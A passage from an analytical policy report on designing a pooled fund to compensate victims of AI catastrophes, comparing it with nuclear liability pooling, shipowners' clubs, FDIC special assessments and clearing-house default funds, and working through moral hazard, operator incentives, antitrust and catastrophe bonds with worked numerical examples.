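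The owners pay in yearly instalments of no more than $24.7m per reactor. If an accident did $10bn of damage, insurance would pay $0.5bn and the owners would owe the other $9.5bn, or $100m per reactor. At the maximum rate, they would take just over four years to pay it, and almost seven for the largest accidents. The Congressional Research Service points out that the yearly limit could slow down payments to victims. The scheme also can't pay out more than 15% of its money until a federal court approves a plan for who gets paid first.

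Even so, sharing has raised far more than other countries require of their nuclear operators. In 2020 the American total was $13.4bn, more than the private money available in the next ten countries combined. Of those ten, only Germany had a similar second layer. Japan required its operators to have about $1.1bn available, and the damage from Fukushima has passed $90bn, according to press reports that the Congressional Research Service cites.

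That comparison also supports critics who call the American cap a subsidy, since an accident on the scale of Fukushima could cost several times the industry's limit. Supporters reply that victims can at least be sure of the first $16bn.

#### Three Mile Island

The scheme's largest test came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that insurance money was available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. Insurers advanced living expenses to the evacuated families and asked them to return whatever they did not spend. Some did, sending back several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic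 losses.

By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, the insurers had paid about $71m, including legal costs, roughly half of the $140m available in the first layer. Price-Anderson is good evidence that money set aside beforehand can reach people within days, and that companies will accept a capped debt for each other's accidents. But no accident has ever reached the second layer, so nobody knows how well the assessments would work.

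The owners probably would not have agreed without the cap. A representative of American Nuclear Insurers told a Senate hearing in 2002 that very few utilities would accept responsibility for an accident on the other side of the country if their liability were not capped.

Charging the same amount per reactor produces an odd result for small reactors. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would count as one large reactor and owe up to $165.9m. A plant with six of NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors would owe nothing in the second layer, because each reactor is below the 100-megawatt threshold. An AI fund that charged for each large model would have the same problem if a developer trained several models just under its threshold. The fund could avoid this by basing its calls on everything a company trains.

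### What stands behind the owners' promise

Each year, reactor owners must show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that they could pay their deferred premiums. *§ 140.21 Licensee guarantees of payment of deferred premiums* accepts several kinds of guarantee. An owner can provide a surety bond or a letter of credit, in which another company promises to pay if the owner doesn't. It can arrange a loan in advance or have a third party hold government securities in escrow. It can also submit a certified financial statement showing that it has enough cash or could generate enough within three months. Arceneaux and colleagues found that owners most often rely on their cash flow, which is the weakest of these guarantees because it can disappear.

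If an owner did not pay, American Nuclear Insurers would advance up to $30m for one accident and recover it later with interest. That would cover little more than one reactor's instalment for one year, and the government would have to cover the rest. Under FindLaw's *§ 10.140.22 Commission guarantee and reimbursement agreements*, which reproduces the federal rule, the Commission pays what the owner owes and the owner must reimburse it. Owners who rely on a financial statement pay only $1,000 a year for this guarantee.

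To find out whether owners could afford their instalments, Arceneaux and colleagues subtracted charges of $5m to $150m per reactor from the 2018 accounts of eight power companies. They concluded that seven of the eight could afford somewhere between $20m and $50m per reactor each year. The limit on instalments was then about $20.5m. For Exelon, which owned the equivalent of more than 17 reactors, a charge of $20m per reactor would have cut earnings per share by 12%, and a charge of $50m by 37%.

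The exception was FirstEnergy, whose generation subsidiary had filed for bankruptcy in March 2018. It would have run short of cash even at $5m per reactor. Another of the eight, the Californian utility PG&E, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, although it still had plenty of cash coming in. The test also covered only one year, and the report concedes that a company might manage three payments of $20m but not a fourth.

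A more serious weakness is that the test used accounts from a year without an accident. This matters less for companies that also run other kinds of power station, because people still need electricity after a nuclear disaster. Even so, Japan had shut down all its reactors by May 2012, little more than a year after Fukushima, and their owners had to buy fuel for other plants instead.

### Shipowners, insurers and banks

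Shipowners have more layers of cover between an accident and a call on their competitors. They belong to 12 mutual clubs, which together cover more than 90% of the world's large commercial ships. Afroze reports that a club pays the first $10m of a claim itself and shares anything above that with the other clubs. For 2025–26 the clubs had also bought reinsurance for claims up to $3.1bn. They would share anything above that under an "overspill" agreement, which takes the total to about $9bn.

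A $5bn claim would therefore leave $1.9bn for overspill calls, which the clubs could spread across shipowners worldwide. A collision in one port would not stop most shipowners from carrying cargo and earning the money to pay. An AI fund could also draw on reinsurance before imposing assessments. If reinsurers took on $10bn, the other developers would owe $4.5bn instead of $14.5bn after the $40bn disaster. The fund would have difficulty finding reinsurers willing to sell that much cover for AI.

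Friedman based his plan on state guaranty associations, which charge the surviving insurers after a competitor fails. Most states cap the annual charge at 1% or 2% of the premiums an insurer collects in that state. If that is too little, the association can keep charging in later years.

Suppose an AI fund limited its yearly calls to 2% of revenue, and B, C, D and E had combined revenue of $200bn. They would pay $4bn a year and take seven years to pay $28bn. If the disaster halved their revenue, they would pay $2bn a year and take 14 years. A limit based on revenue would protect the developers from bankruptcy, but the more a disaster reduced their revenue, the longer the victims would wait.

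The best evidence that a regulator can collect a large assessment comes from banking. When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, protected all their depositors, including those with more than the insured $250,000. In November 2023 it ordered the industry to cover the cost of protecting the uninsured deposits, then estimated at about $16.3bn. That is about the most that reactor owners and their insurers could pay under Price-Anderson. A little over 100 large banking groups had to pay, in eight quarterly instalments starting in 2024. Banks with more uninsured deposits owed more, because they had gained most from the rescue.

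Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday, and its depositors could reach their money the following Monday, long before any other bank had paid toward the losses. The FDIC could act that quickly because it already had a large fund and could borrow from the Treasury. An AI fund would need something similar, such as a credit line it could use to pay hospitals at once and repay as the developers' instalments came in.

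But the banks were in a good position to pay. The bill was less than a tenth of what American banks earn in a year, and they began paying more than a year after the panic. Some of the largest had gained deposits as customers left smaller banks. B might similarly gain customers if the public blamed A for a disaster, but it would lose customers along with A if people blamed AI in general.

### When the disaster also hurts those who must pay

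Wrong-way risk is much greater for an AI fund than for the nuclear scheme. Duke Energy owned the equivalent of about nine reactors in 2018. Its maximum yearly instalment would have been about $190m, less than 1% of its $24.5bn revenue, and most of its customers would have had to keep buying electricity.

By comparison, a hypothetical developer B has revenue of $60bn a year, spends $50bn and holds $15bn in cash, so in a normal year it could pay its maximum assessment of $10bn. After the disaster, nervous customers stop using its models and its revenue falls by 40%, to $36bn. It can cut its spending only to $45bn because of its long computing contracts. B loses $9bn that year and has $6bn left, so it cannot pay the $10bn. It would also owe the fund another $5bn to replace its original contribution.

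Customers could leave B even if they still trusted it. Trout and colleagues expect that after an AI catastrophe insurers would rush to exclude AI from their policies, and companies would then refuse to use AI without cover. They compare this to what happened after the September 11 attacks, when insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which grounded airlines and halted large building projects. The lives and property destroyed accounted for only about $56bn of the attacks' total cost, or just over a third, and Trout and colleagues attribute most of the rest to fear.

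B might also be unable to borrow the money or raise it by selling shares. Trout and colleagues point out that AI-related companies had accounted for about three quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since the launch of ChatGPT. They warn that a catastrophic failure could trigger a sell-off, make loans harder to get and lead to new restrictions on AI. A government might, for instance, order every developer to suspend its most capable models until it understood what had gone wrong with A's.

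B might also face claims of its own. If its model had the same flaw as A's, the operator would be asking B to help pay A's victims just when B needed the money to pay its own.

The table shows what would happen if neither B nor C could pay anything after a disaster large enough to require the full $28bn.

| Developer | Contribution already used | Maximum assessment | Amount that arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
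| B | $5bn | $10bn | $0 |
| C | $4bn | $8bn | $0 |
| D | $3bn | $6bn | $6bn |
| E | $2bn | $4bn | $4bn |
| Total | $14bn | $28bn | $10bn |

The victims would get $35.5bn in total instead of $53.5bn. The operator could not ask D and E for more, because both would already have reached their caps.

This case may be too pessimistic for developers as rich as Anthropic, which could pay a $10bn assessment from its cash. But developers spend heavily, and by the time of a disaster they may have spent the cash the operator saw on new data centers. Cont's advice to leave assessments out of stress tests therefore applies even more strongly to an AI fund, unless something stronger than a developer's own accounts secures the payment.

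### Making the money more likely to arrive

A letter of credit would let the operator collect from a bank if a developer failed to pay. If the bank charged 1.5% a year, covering B's $10bn would cost $150m a year, compared with the $800m B would lose by paying the money in advance. The bank would want to be sure that B could repay it, and might demand collateral, which would raise the cost.

Most letters of credit also expire after a year or so. If B had a worrying accident in March, its bank could refuse to renew in June, just as the risk was rising. The fund's rules could let the operator draw the full $10bn whenever a bank declined to renew, though that would give B a sudden bill before anyone had suffered a loss. The operator should also spread the letters across many banks and avoid those that have lent heavily to AI companies, since a crash in the AI industry could weaken those banks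 too.

Instalments would make default less likely. If the four developers paid the $28bn over seven years, B would owe about $1.4bn a year, which it might manage even after a bad year. Victims should not have to wait that long, so the operator could borrow against the payments. At 8% interest, $4bn a year for seven years would repay a loan of about $20.8bn taken out today, with the remaining $7.2bn going on interest. A lender would offer less, or charge more, if it thought one of the developers might go bankrupt within the seven years.

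Some developers belong to companies with other sources of income. Google's parent, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising and could probably pay an assessment even after customers had lost confidence in its AI models. The parent would have to guarantee the payment in writing, because otherwise it could let the subsidiary fail. FirstEnergy, for example, stayed in business after its generation subsidiary went bankrupt. A rule that every developer must have such a guarantee would favour the largest technology companies, and independent developers would have to buy a letter of credit instead. The guarantee would become less valuable as the parent's other businesses came to depend on AI.

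The law could also put assessments ahead of a bankrupt developer's other debts. Suppose B collapses with $20bn of assets, owing $40bn to lenders and suppliers and $10bn to the fund. If all creditors rank equally, each gets 40 cents on the dollar and the fund receives $4bn. If the fund comes first, it receives its full $10bn and the others get 25 cents on the dollar. Lenders would expect this and charge developers more from the start. An extra half a percentage point of interest on $40bn of debt would cost B another $200m a year. Priority would achieve little if lenders had already taken B's chips and data centers as collateral, unless the law put the fund ahead of those lenders too.

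An AI fund could combine these measures to keep the cost down. An earlier version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule required owners to guarantee $15m per reactor, the yearly limit that Congress set in 2005, when the full assessment was $95.8m. If B, C, D and E likewise guaranteed only the first of seven yearly instalments, they would need letters of credit for $4bn, which would cost $60m a year. After a disaster at A, the operator could then count on $29.5bn from the $25.5bn already in the fund and the first instalment. It should treat the other $24bn as uncertain.

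## Moral hazard and who loses money first

A fund that pays victims reliably could also make disasters more likely. If B, C, D and E cover part of the damage that A's models cause, A has less reason to prevent it. The size of this effect depends mainly on how much of its own money A loses before the others start paying. The operator has a similar problem, since it sets the collateral requirements but may lose very little if they are too low.

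### How much care a developer would buy

Suppose a developer could cause one kind of disaster, which would do $100bn of damage. If the developer spends nothing on care, the disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year. Care includes safety testing, security and the sales the developer loses by releasing a model later. Every extra $0.35bn a year it spends on care halves that chance.

If the developer spends *x* billion dollars a year on care, the yearly risk of disaster is *p*(*x*) = 0.02e<sup>–*x*/0.5</sup>. The developer chooses *x* to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, where *L* is its own loss in a disaster, in billions of dollars. When *L* is above 25, this gives *x* = 0.5 ln(*L*/25). With $25bn or less to lose, the developer spends nothing, because even the first dollar of care would reduce its expected loss by no more than a dollar.

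| Developer's own loss | Yearly spending on care | Yearly risk | Spending plus expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | $0.69bn | 0.5% | $1.19bn |
| $40bn | $0.24bn | 1.25% | $1.49bn |
| $30bn | $0.09bn | 1.67% | $1.76bn |
| $11bn | $0 | 2% | $2bn |

In an example with invented figures, a developer that had to pay for all the damage would spend $0.69bn a year on safety. A developer with only $40bn to lose would spend about a third as much, and the risk would be two and a half times as high. This is the judgment-proof problem, and it exists even without a shared fund. Nobody knows how much risk a dollar of AI safety work removes, but in any model of this kind, a developer with less to lose takes less care.

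Trout mentions a complication from the economics literature. If a company would lose everything in a disaster, care is slightly cheaper than it looks, because victims cannot take money the company has already spent. At a 1.25% risk of disaster, the discount is about one cent on the dollar, too small to matter here.

### When competitors should start paying

Under Friedman's basic plan, the other developers pay only after the responsible one has run out of money. Friedman compares this to an insurance deductible as large as the whole company. If A has $40bn, the rule leaves it in the second row of the table, where it would be without a fund, so A is no less careful and the victims get more money. If the others instead started paying after A had paid $30bn, A would cut its spending on care by more than half, and the yearly risk would rise by a third.

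The example fund could do worse than that, because the operator and the other members pay the losses beyond A's first $11bn. This did no harm when A had no other money. But if A had $40bn and nobody collected the remaining $29bn, A would be in the bottom row and would spend nothing on care. The fund can still pay victims quickly in the usual order, as long as it then collects the $29bn from A and repays the other members.

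Friedman's exceptions for developers that seem too valuable to lose could increase risk. Suppose A's owners also expect $60bn of future profits that they would lose if the company collapsed. They then have $100bn at stake, so A spends $0.69bn a year on care even though it could pay victims only $40bn. If the fund stepped in after $30bn and kept A in business, the owners would keep the future profits and have only $30bn at stake. The yearly risk would then rise from 0.5% to 1.67%.

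Friedman would make a rescue less attractive by treating the money as a loan, or by denying the company government grants and legal safe harbors. A loan is the better option because it makes A bear the cost. But if A's owners would otherwise lose everything in a bankruptcy, even a loan leaves them better off.

But a company can keep operating during bankruptcy, as the Californian utility PG&E did. A court could let A continue under new owners, with its staff and safety research in place, while the old shareholders lost their investment. That would deal with most of Friedman's worry without sparing the people who had profited from the risk.

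### Charging for risk

Rules about who pays first can at best leave A as careful as it would be without a fund. To make A more careful than that, the operator has to charge it for the risk it creates. Suppose A pays the first $40bn of any damage, plus a yearly fee equal to the expected cost to everyone else. The fee is $0.75bn at a risk of 1.25% and $0.3bn at 0.5%. Spending another $0.46bn a year on care lowers the risk from 1.25% to 0.5%, which saves A $0.45bn in fees and $0.3bn in its own expected losses. A therefore spends the full $0.69bn.

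No operator could measure A's risk that accurately. If the fee reflected only half of each change in risk, A would spend $0.51bn a year and its risk would be about 0.7%, still well below 1.25%.

Contributions to a default fund are a weaker incentive than fees, because A gets its contribution back if nothing goes wrong. With the returns assumed earlier, having $1bn less in the fund is worth only $80m a year to A. To match the $0.45bn saving in fees, the operator would have to cut a safer A's $11bn contribution by about $5.6bn, or roughly half. A clearing house can rely on deposits because it recalculates margin every day as positions change. An AI fund should probably charge a fee as well, and could use the income to pay for inspections.

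The charge has to depend on how careful the developer is, unlike the old nuclear fees or the fixed tax per barrel of oil that mainly pays for America's Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund. Trout expects national compensation funds like this one to produce the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance, and considers them reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

According to Trout, insurance makes companies more careful despite moral hazard only if they had too little reason to be careful without it and the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh the effect of protecting them from losses. Both conditions are more likely to hold for rare, severe accidents. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while cover for catastrophes such as oil spills and leaking waste tanks seems to have made them more careful. People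 in the industry told Trout that insurers give much more attention to policies above about $100m.

There is also direct evidence that monitoring reduces risk. In one American study, drivers who agreed to let an insurer track their driving for a possible discount became 30% safer. They were already safer than average when they signed up, so the result may not apply to reckless drivers or reckless AI developers.

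Legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could price AI risks in a way that encourages safety. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) accepts that the prices may be crude but replies that even a premium based only on a company's size and the scale of its deployment would make the company more cautious about expanding. This is a fair point, though such a premium still would not reward more careful testing.

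Insurers can also reduce what a company owes without reducing the harm. After some cyberattacks, insurers have provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because a written report might have proved negligence. The company then learned less about how to prevent the next attack. An AI fund's operator would have the same temptation after a disaster. This is another reason to prefer strict liability, under which hiding evidence of carelessness saves much less money.

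### Whether competitors would watch each other

Friedman expects pooling to make the whole industry safer because each developer would have a reason to watch the others. If one developer seemed to be taking more risks because its competitors would share the bill, those competitors would have more reason to put pressure on it. Friedman therefore sees some moral hazard as useful. The public already bears the cost when a company cannot pay, and the fund would shift that cost to companies that understand the technology and can reduce its risks.

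The other four members would have a substantial incentive to make A more careful. If A has $40bn and causes $100bn of damage, with no cap, the other four owe $15bn each on average. If they could get A to cut its yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.5%, each would save about $113m a year in expected payments, or about $450m in total. A would be about $160m a year worse off, because the extra care would cost it more than it saved. The others could compensate A and still come out ahead. Under the example fund's caps, the four could lose at most $42bn instead of $60bn, so their combined saving would be about $315m a year.

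But each of the four would prefer the others to do the work. If a proper inspection programme cost $150m a year, no developer would pay for it alone to save $113m, even though the four together would save three times the cost. Trout describes the same problem with safety research, where one company pays and its rivals copy the results. A single fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood can solve this problem, because it benefits when any house becomes safer. The operator of an AI fund could do the same by collecting $30m from each of the five developers and running the inspections itself.

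Competitors would also struggle to get the information they needed. To judge A's safety, B's engineers would have to see its unreleased models, its test results and its security arrangements. A would be foolish to show these to a rival. Without that access, B could test only the models A sells, and would learn little about the ones A uses internally.

Shared faults are harder still. Suppose B discovers a trick that defeats a safety filter that A also uses. Warning A would help protect people whom either company's system might harm. But if the operator heard about the warning, it might demand more collateral from B, and in a later lawsuit the warning would prove that B had known about the fault. B might therefore quietly fix only its own filter. The fund's rules could encourage honesty by charging developers nothing extra for faults they promptly report and repair, and much more for faults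 they hide.

Research on clearing houses seems to contradict Friedman. *Central counterparty capitalization and misaligned incentives* (Huang, 2019) summarises a 2012 model by the economists Biais, Heider and Hoerova, in which central clearing gives traders less reason to check whether the firms they trade with can pay. This raises the total risk in the market, so the economists concluded that a clearing house should not protect its members completely. In a 2016 model, they found that margin requirements can restore the incentive to check.

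Both views can be right, because traders and AI developers start from different positions. Before central clearing, a bank that traded with a weak firm could lose the whole value of the contract, so it checked the firm first. Clearing reduced the bank's share of that loss. An AI developer currently owes nothing when a competitor's victims go unpaid, so a fund would raise the developer's share from zero. Pooling should therefore give developers more reason to monitor each other than they have now, although free-riding and secrecy would prevent much of that monitoring.

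### What the nuclear industry's inspectors achieved

American reactor owners watch each other. In 1979, after Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and rates their safety but usually keeps the ratings private. The owners also insure each other through a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). According to Trout, serious safety incidents have fallen by more than a factor of ten, and insurers deserve a good part of the credit.

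A blog post by Reddy argues that INPO emerged partly because reactor owners realised they could be charged for someone else's negligence. That would be strong evidence for Friedman's theory, but the sums were small. In 1979 an owner could owe at most $5m per reactor for an accident elsewhere. The owners probably worried more about losing their own plants, or about another meltdown turning the public against nuclear power. AI developers already have a similar worry about public opinion, but they have not yet created anything like INPO.

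The drop in incidents also has several possible causes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was inspecting the same plants, and owners had years of operating experience to learn from. Utilities could also cooperate more easily than AI developers can, because most American utilities at the time were local monopolies. A power company in Ohio lost no customers by explaining a faulty valve to one in Georgia, but an AI developer that explains its safety methods to a rival might also reveal how its best model works.

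NEIL has another advantage over an AI fund because it covers its members' own plants, so it can learn from accidents that never hurt the public. An AI fund that covers only catastrophic harm to outsiders might go ten years without a serious claim, so its inspectors would have to learn from near misses. This is one reason to make developers report them.

The nuclear record is more convincing evidence that inspectors can tell a safe plant from a dangerous one. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers harm to the public, employs nuclear engineers and adds a surcharge to a plant's premium if an inspection goes badly. Trout reports that these surcharges correlate with the regulator's findings and with INPO's safety index. Insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of reactor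 operation. The leading government report had estimated once in 20,000 years, and later experience was closer to the insurers' figure. Premiums normally include a margin for profit and uncertainty, so the insurers' accuracy may have been partly luck.

Trout's preferred design for AI borrows from both nuclear insurers. The law would require the few leading developers to carry at least about $2bn of cover for named catastrophes, and would bar them from buying it from captives, which are insurers they own. Large technology companies already use captives, but these do nothing to coordinate safety across an industry. The government would encourage the developers to form a mutual. If they refused, it could make insurers set up a joint pool, which would charge more.

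Trout prefers a mutual mainly because nearly all the well-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals. The members benefit directly from fewer losses, and the insurer can borrow their experts. Companies in the nuclear industry lend engineers to the common effort, and Trout suggests that AI developers do the same. An engineer on loan from one developer could inspect another under a confidentiality agreement, although the inspected developer might reasonably object if that engineer returned to their employer six months later.

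### Antitrust law

Competitors that inspect each other and agree on safety rules may look as if they are colluding. American courts judge most agreements of this kind under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Friedman expects honest safety agreements to pass this test. Courts treat price fixing as illegal in itself, without weighing its benefits.

Developers have reason to worry that a shared loss fund would expose them to lawsuits. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). This is only an allegation, and public statements are fairly weak evidence of a secret deal. A loss fund would give a plaintiff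 much more evidence because it would involve written rules, regular meetings and shared money.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI companies agree to restrict the development of increasingly powerful models, according to *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (do Rosario, 2026). A fund could unintentionally have a similar effect. If the operator demanded another $5bn of collateral for every model above a certain capability level, all five developers might delay their next release, and customers could argue that the developers had agreed to the delay.

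Trout points out that the McCarran-Ferguson Act already shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law, which would give a mutual some protection. The Act does not protect boycotts, so a mutual could not exclude a developer arbitrarily. That limit would matter a great deal if developers needed membership to operate, since expulsion would put a company out of business. A clearing-house fund also might not count as insurance. Friedman's idea of a statutory exemption would therefore be safer.

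The exemption should cover inspections, incident reports and the collateral rules, but not prices or release dates. If a regulator approved the collateral rules, the developers would not be setting them for one another. Confidential information should stay with the operator's staff. B would learn that A had a powerful new model even from a notice that A's collateral had risen by $5bn, so the operator might have to publish such changes late or only as totals.

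### Why the operator needs money at risk

If developers cannot inspect each other properly, someone else has to inspect them. Kuong and Maurin reach a similar conclusion about clearing houses in *The Design of a Central Counterparty*. Sharing losses weakens members' own risk management, and in large markets, monitoring by the clearing house reduces this problem. To give the clearing house a reason to monitor properly, the members make it put up capital and give it a junior claim, which loses money before theirs does. Their result may not carry over fully to a fund with five members, because that is a small market.

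A clearing house that has little to lose may set margins too low. Suppose higher margins would drive away some trades and cost it $2m a year in fees, but would cut the yearly chance of losing its stake from 2% to 1%. With a $40m stake, the higher margins would save the owners only $0.4m a year on average, so they keep margins low. Raising margins would pay for itself only if the stake were at least $200m.

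Huang models this formally. Some traders own a risky asset and buy protection from others against a fall in its value. The sellers differ in how well they can limit their losses, but the clearing house cannot see this, so it requires the same collateral from all of them. When the asset fails, a seller defaults if it owes more than its collateral. Higher collateral therefore reduces defaults, but it also reduces trading and fee income.

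Without a capital requirement, a profit-seeking clearing house in this model puts up no capital and asks for little collateral. Its owners cannot lose more than they have invested, so they prefer to invest nothing and leave the remaining losses to the surviving members. If the fee per contract is low, requiring the clearing house to hold enough capital corrects this, because it then asks for enough collateral to prevent defaults altogether. If the fee is high, it keeps collateral low to attract more contracts, however much capital it has to hold, and the capital only helps to pay for the resulting defaults.

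For an AI fund, this suggests that how the operator earns its money matters as much as the size of its stake. An operator paid by usage of the developers' models would lose income whenever it slowed a release. A fixed yearly budget would remove the temptation to avoid slowing releases. Having only one operator would also remove it, because developers could not threaten to move to a more lenient one.

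### The evidence from real clearing houses

Huang tested the theory on public data from 44 clearing houses in 16 groups, covering the third quarter of 2015 to the end of 2017. Among profit-seeking clearing houses, a 1% larger stake was associated with initial margin more than 0.6% higher. Huang controlled for permanent differences between clearing houses and for changes in each jurisdiction over time, such as stricter supervision. Profit-seeking clearing houses had stakes roughly 60–70% smaller than those of user-owned ones of similar size.

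The first result has another possible explanation. A larger stake protects the members' default fund, so members may feel safer and take bigger risks. The clearing house would then collect more margin simply because there was more risk to cover.

To get around this problem, Huang and Takáts, in *Model Risk at Central Counterparties*, looked at how often margin turned out to be too small, using data from 2015 to 2018 on 39 clearing-house groups with 120 separate services. They counted margin breaches, measured the average and worst breach sizes, and compared the share of cases the margin covered with the clearing house's own target.

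Larger stakes were associated with better results on all five measures. Capital that the clearing house held for other purposes, and would not lose in a member's default, had no consistent relationship with the results. This contrast is the most persuasive part of the study because it suggests that the risk of losing capital matters more than the amount a clearing house holds.

But the evidence is statistically weak. Only two of the five results are significant at the usual 5% level, and the other three are significant only at 10%. The regressions explain about 1% or less of the variation in four of the measures and under 10% in the fifth, so a clearing house's stake is a poor guide to how well its margins will perform. Huang and Takáts also warn that causation could run the other way, because a clearing house that already trusts its margin calculations may be more willing to put up its own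 money to show its confidence.

The stakes in the data were also small, averaging about $39m, compared with default funds of $1.3bn and initial margin of $9bn. The operator's $0.5bn in the AI example is 2.5% of the default fund, close to the 3% average for clearing houses. That average is a poor target. Nasdaq's first-loss stake was about 4% of its members' commodities fund, and Nasdaq still set the margin on Einar Aas's position far too low.

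### Who should own the operator

The developers could own the operator, as in a mutual. Huang's results seem to favour this, since user-owned clearing houses hold more capital than profit-seeking ones, but in the model they also set lower collateral because they consider its cost to their members. That is sensible when everyone affected by a default is a member. Here the victims would be outsiders, so five developers that owned the fund could save money by keeping collateral low and leaving hospitals with the unpaid damage.

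Large members could also dominate the board. Huang notes that, in practice, user-owned clearing houses are mostly owned by a few big members. Trout thinks a mutual would be independent enough because no single member would control its board, but A and B pay $11bn of the $20bn default fund, so together they could outvote the other three if votes followed contributions. Giving each developer one vote would fix that, but all five would still benefit from low collateral, so outsiders would still need a majority.

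Outside investors are the obvious alternative. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points to American car insurers, which pay for an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. The insurers want accurate ratings because they pay when someone gets hurt. An inspector hired by an AI developer has no such reason to be strict, and might lose the contract if it were. By the same logic, insurers or reinsurers could own the fund's operator and put up its stake.

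The stake would have to be large enough to outweigh whatever the operator gained by being lenient. Suppose stricter collateral would cost the operator's owners $20m a year and lower their annual chance of losing the stake from 2% to 1%. With a stake of $0.5bn, being strict would reduce their expected losses by only $5m a year. They would break even with a stake of $2bn. Insurers have written single policies of about that size for airlines and nuclear operators, so a group of insurers could perhaps afford it.

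Investors would want a return for the risk. At a 5% annual chance of a disaster that wiped out a $2bn stake, the expected loss would be $100m a year. Keeping the money in safe assets would cost another $160m. The developers would have to pay the owners about $260m a year, which is modest compared with the $3.6bn that their own collateral and contributions already cost them. For a $5bn stake, they would pay $650m a year, and it would be harder to argue that the extra money made the operator more careful.

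A larger stake also has drawbacks. Once A's $11bn ran out, the operator would lose its own money next, so it would have a reason to reject valid claims. The independent administrator who decides claims should therefore not work for the operator. Once the operator's first stake was gone, the owners would have no more money at risk while they managed the rest of the loss. To avoid this, the operator could divide its $2bn, putting $1bn before the other members' contributions and $1bn alongside them, much as Eurex does with its second stake.

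A public agency could run the fund instead. It would not need to earn fees or please shareholders, but its staff would lose nothing if they set collateral too low, and developers might lobby the politicians who controlled its budget. Under any of these forms of ownership, it might help to give the managers who set collateral a personal stake. The fund could withhold a third of their pay for five years, and cancel it if a disaster showed that they had ignored clear warnings. A few million dollars is trivial to a reinsurer, but it would matter a great deal to the person deciding whether A's new model needs another $5bn of collateral.

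## Losses larger than the fund

The example fund can pay at most $53.5bn after a disaster at A. Of that, $11bn is A's own money and $28bn would come from assessments on B, C, D and E. The sums below assume that all four pay in full, although wrong-way risk makes that doubtful.

### Three sizes of loss

A $50bn loss is within the limit. The victims receive everything they are owed, and the operator collects $24.5bn of the $28bn that the other developers promised.

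Hurricane Katrina did about $125bn of damage in 2005. If one of A's models caused a loss of that size, the fund would pay 43% of it, and the victims would have to claim the remaining $71.5bn from A. If A had $40bn before the disaster, its bankruptcy could yield another $29bn. If the victims got all of that, they would recover 66% of their losses in total. If A also owed its suppliers $60bn and all these debts ranked equally, the victims would get only about $15.8bn from the bankruptcy and recover 55% in total. The fund would also have a claim on A, for the $42.5bn that the operator and the other developers had paid. The fund's rules should make that claim wait until the victims have been paid in full.

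In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. The fund would pay 0.3% of such a loss.

Larger contributions would help cover a loss as large as Hurricane Katrina's, but would hardly help with one as large as a pandemic's. In the table, each developer's collateral and the operator's stake stay the same, and assessments are still capped at twice each contribution.

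| Default fund | Most the fund could pay | Share of a $50bn loss | Share of a $125bn loss | Share of a $16tn loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | $53.5bn | 100% | 43% | 0.3% |
| $40bn | $101.5bn | 100% | 81% | 0.6% |
| $50bn | $125.5bn | 100% | 100% | 0.8% |
| $200bn | $485.5bn | 100% | 100% | 3% |

The $50bn fund would cost the developers $2.4bn a year in lost returns, on top of the $3.6bn they already give up. B would also have to be able to find up to $25bn after a disaster at A. The richest developers could probably afford these sums, but paying for the pandemic in full would take a default fund of about $6.7 trillion, roughly 50 times the cash Anthropic held before its share sale.

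### Damage and lost output

These percentages depend on what counts as a loss. Nearly half of Cutler and Summers' $16 trillion estimate was lost economic output, and most of the rest was the value they put on deaths and poor health. By the figures Trout and colleagues use, the example fund could have paid 96% of the direct damage from the September 11 attacks but only 36% of the full cost.

The gap could be much wider for AI. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100bn of direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew cover and the economy slowed. If the total loss came to $3 trillion, the fund would pay for more than half of the direct damage but less than 2% of the total.

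Victims could not sue for much of that lost output anyway, because American negligence law mostly denies compensation to people who have suffered only a financial loss. If an attack on a power grid ruins a factory's machines, the owner can usually claim for the machines and for the sales lost while replacing them, but a nearby restaurant that loses customers because the factory has closed usually cannot claim for its lost sales. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that had lost customers after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles.

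Lawmakers can make exceptions, as American oil-spill law does by letting people claim for lost profits. The law behind an AI fund would have to settle in advance whether to allow such claims. Limiting claims to direct damage would make $53.5bn go much further, but only because the restaurant would bear its own loss.

### Catastrophe bonds

A developer can add money above the fund by selling catastrophe bonds. It sets up a separate company, which collects money from investors and keeps it in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly fee called a coupon. If a defined disaster, called the trigger, happens before the bond expires, some or all of the money goes to pay claims and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back. Because the money is collected before the disaster, a slump in the AI industry cannot stop the payment, whereas it could stop developers from paying an assessment.

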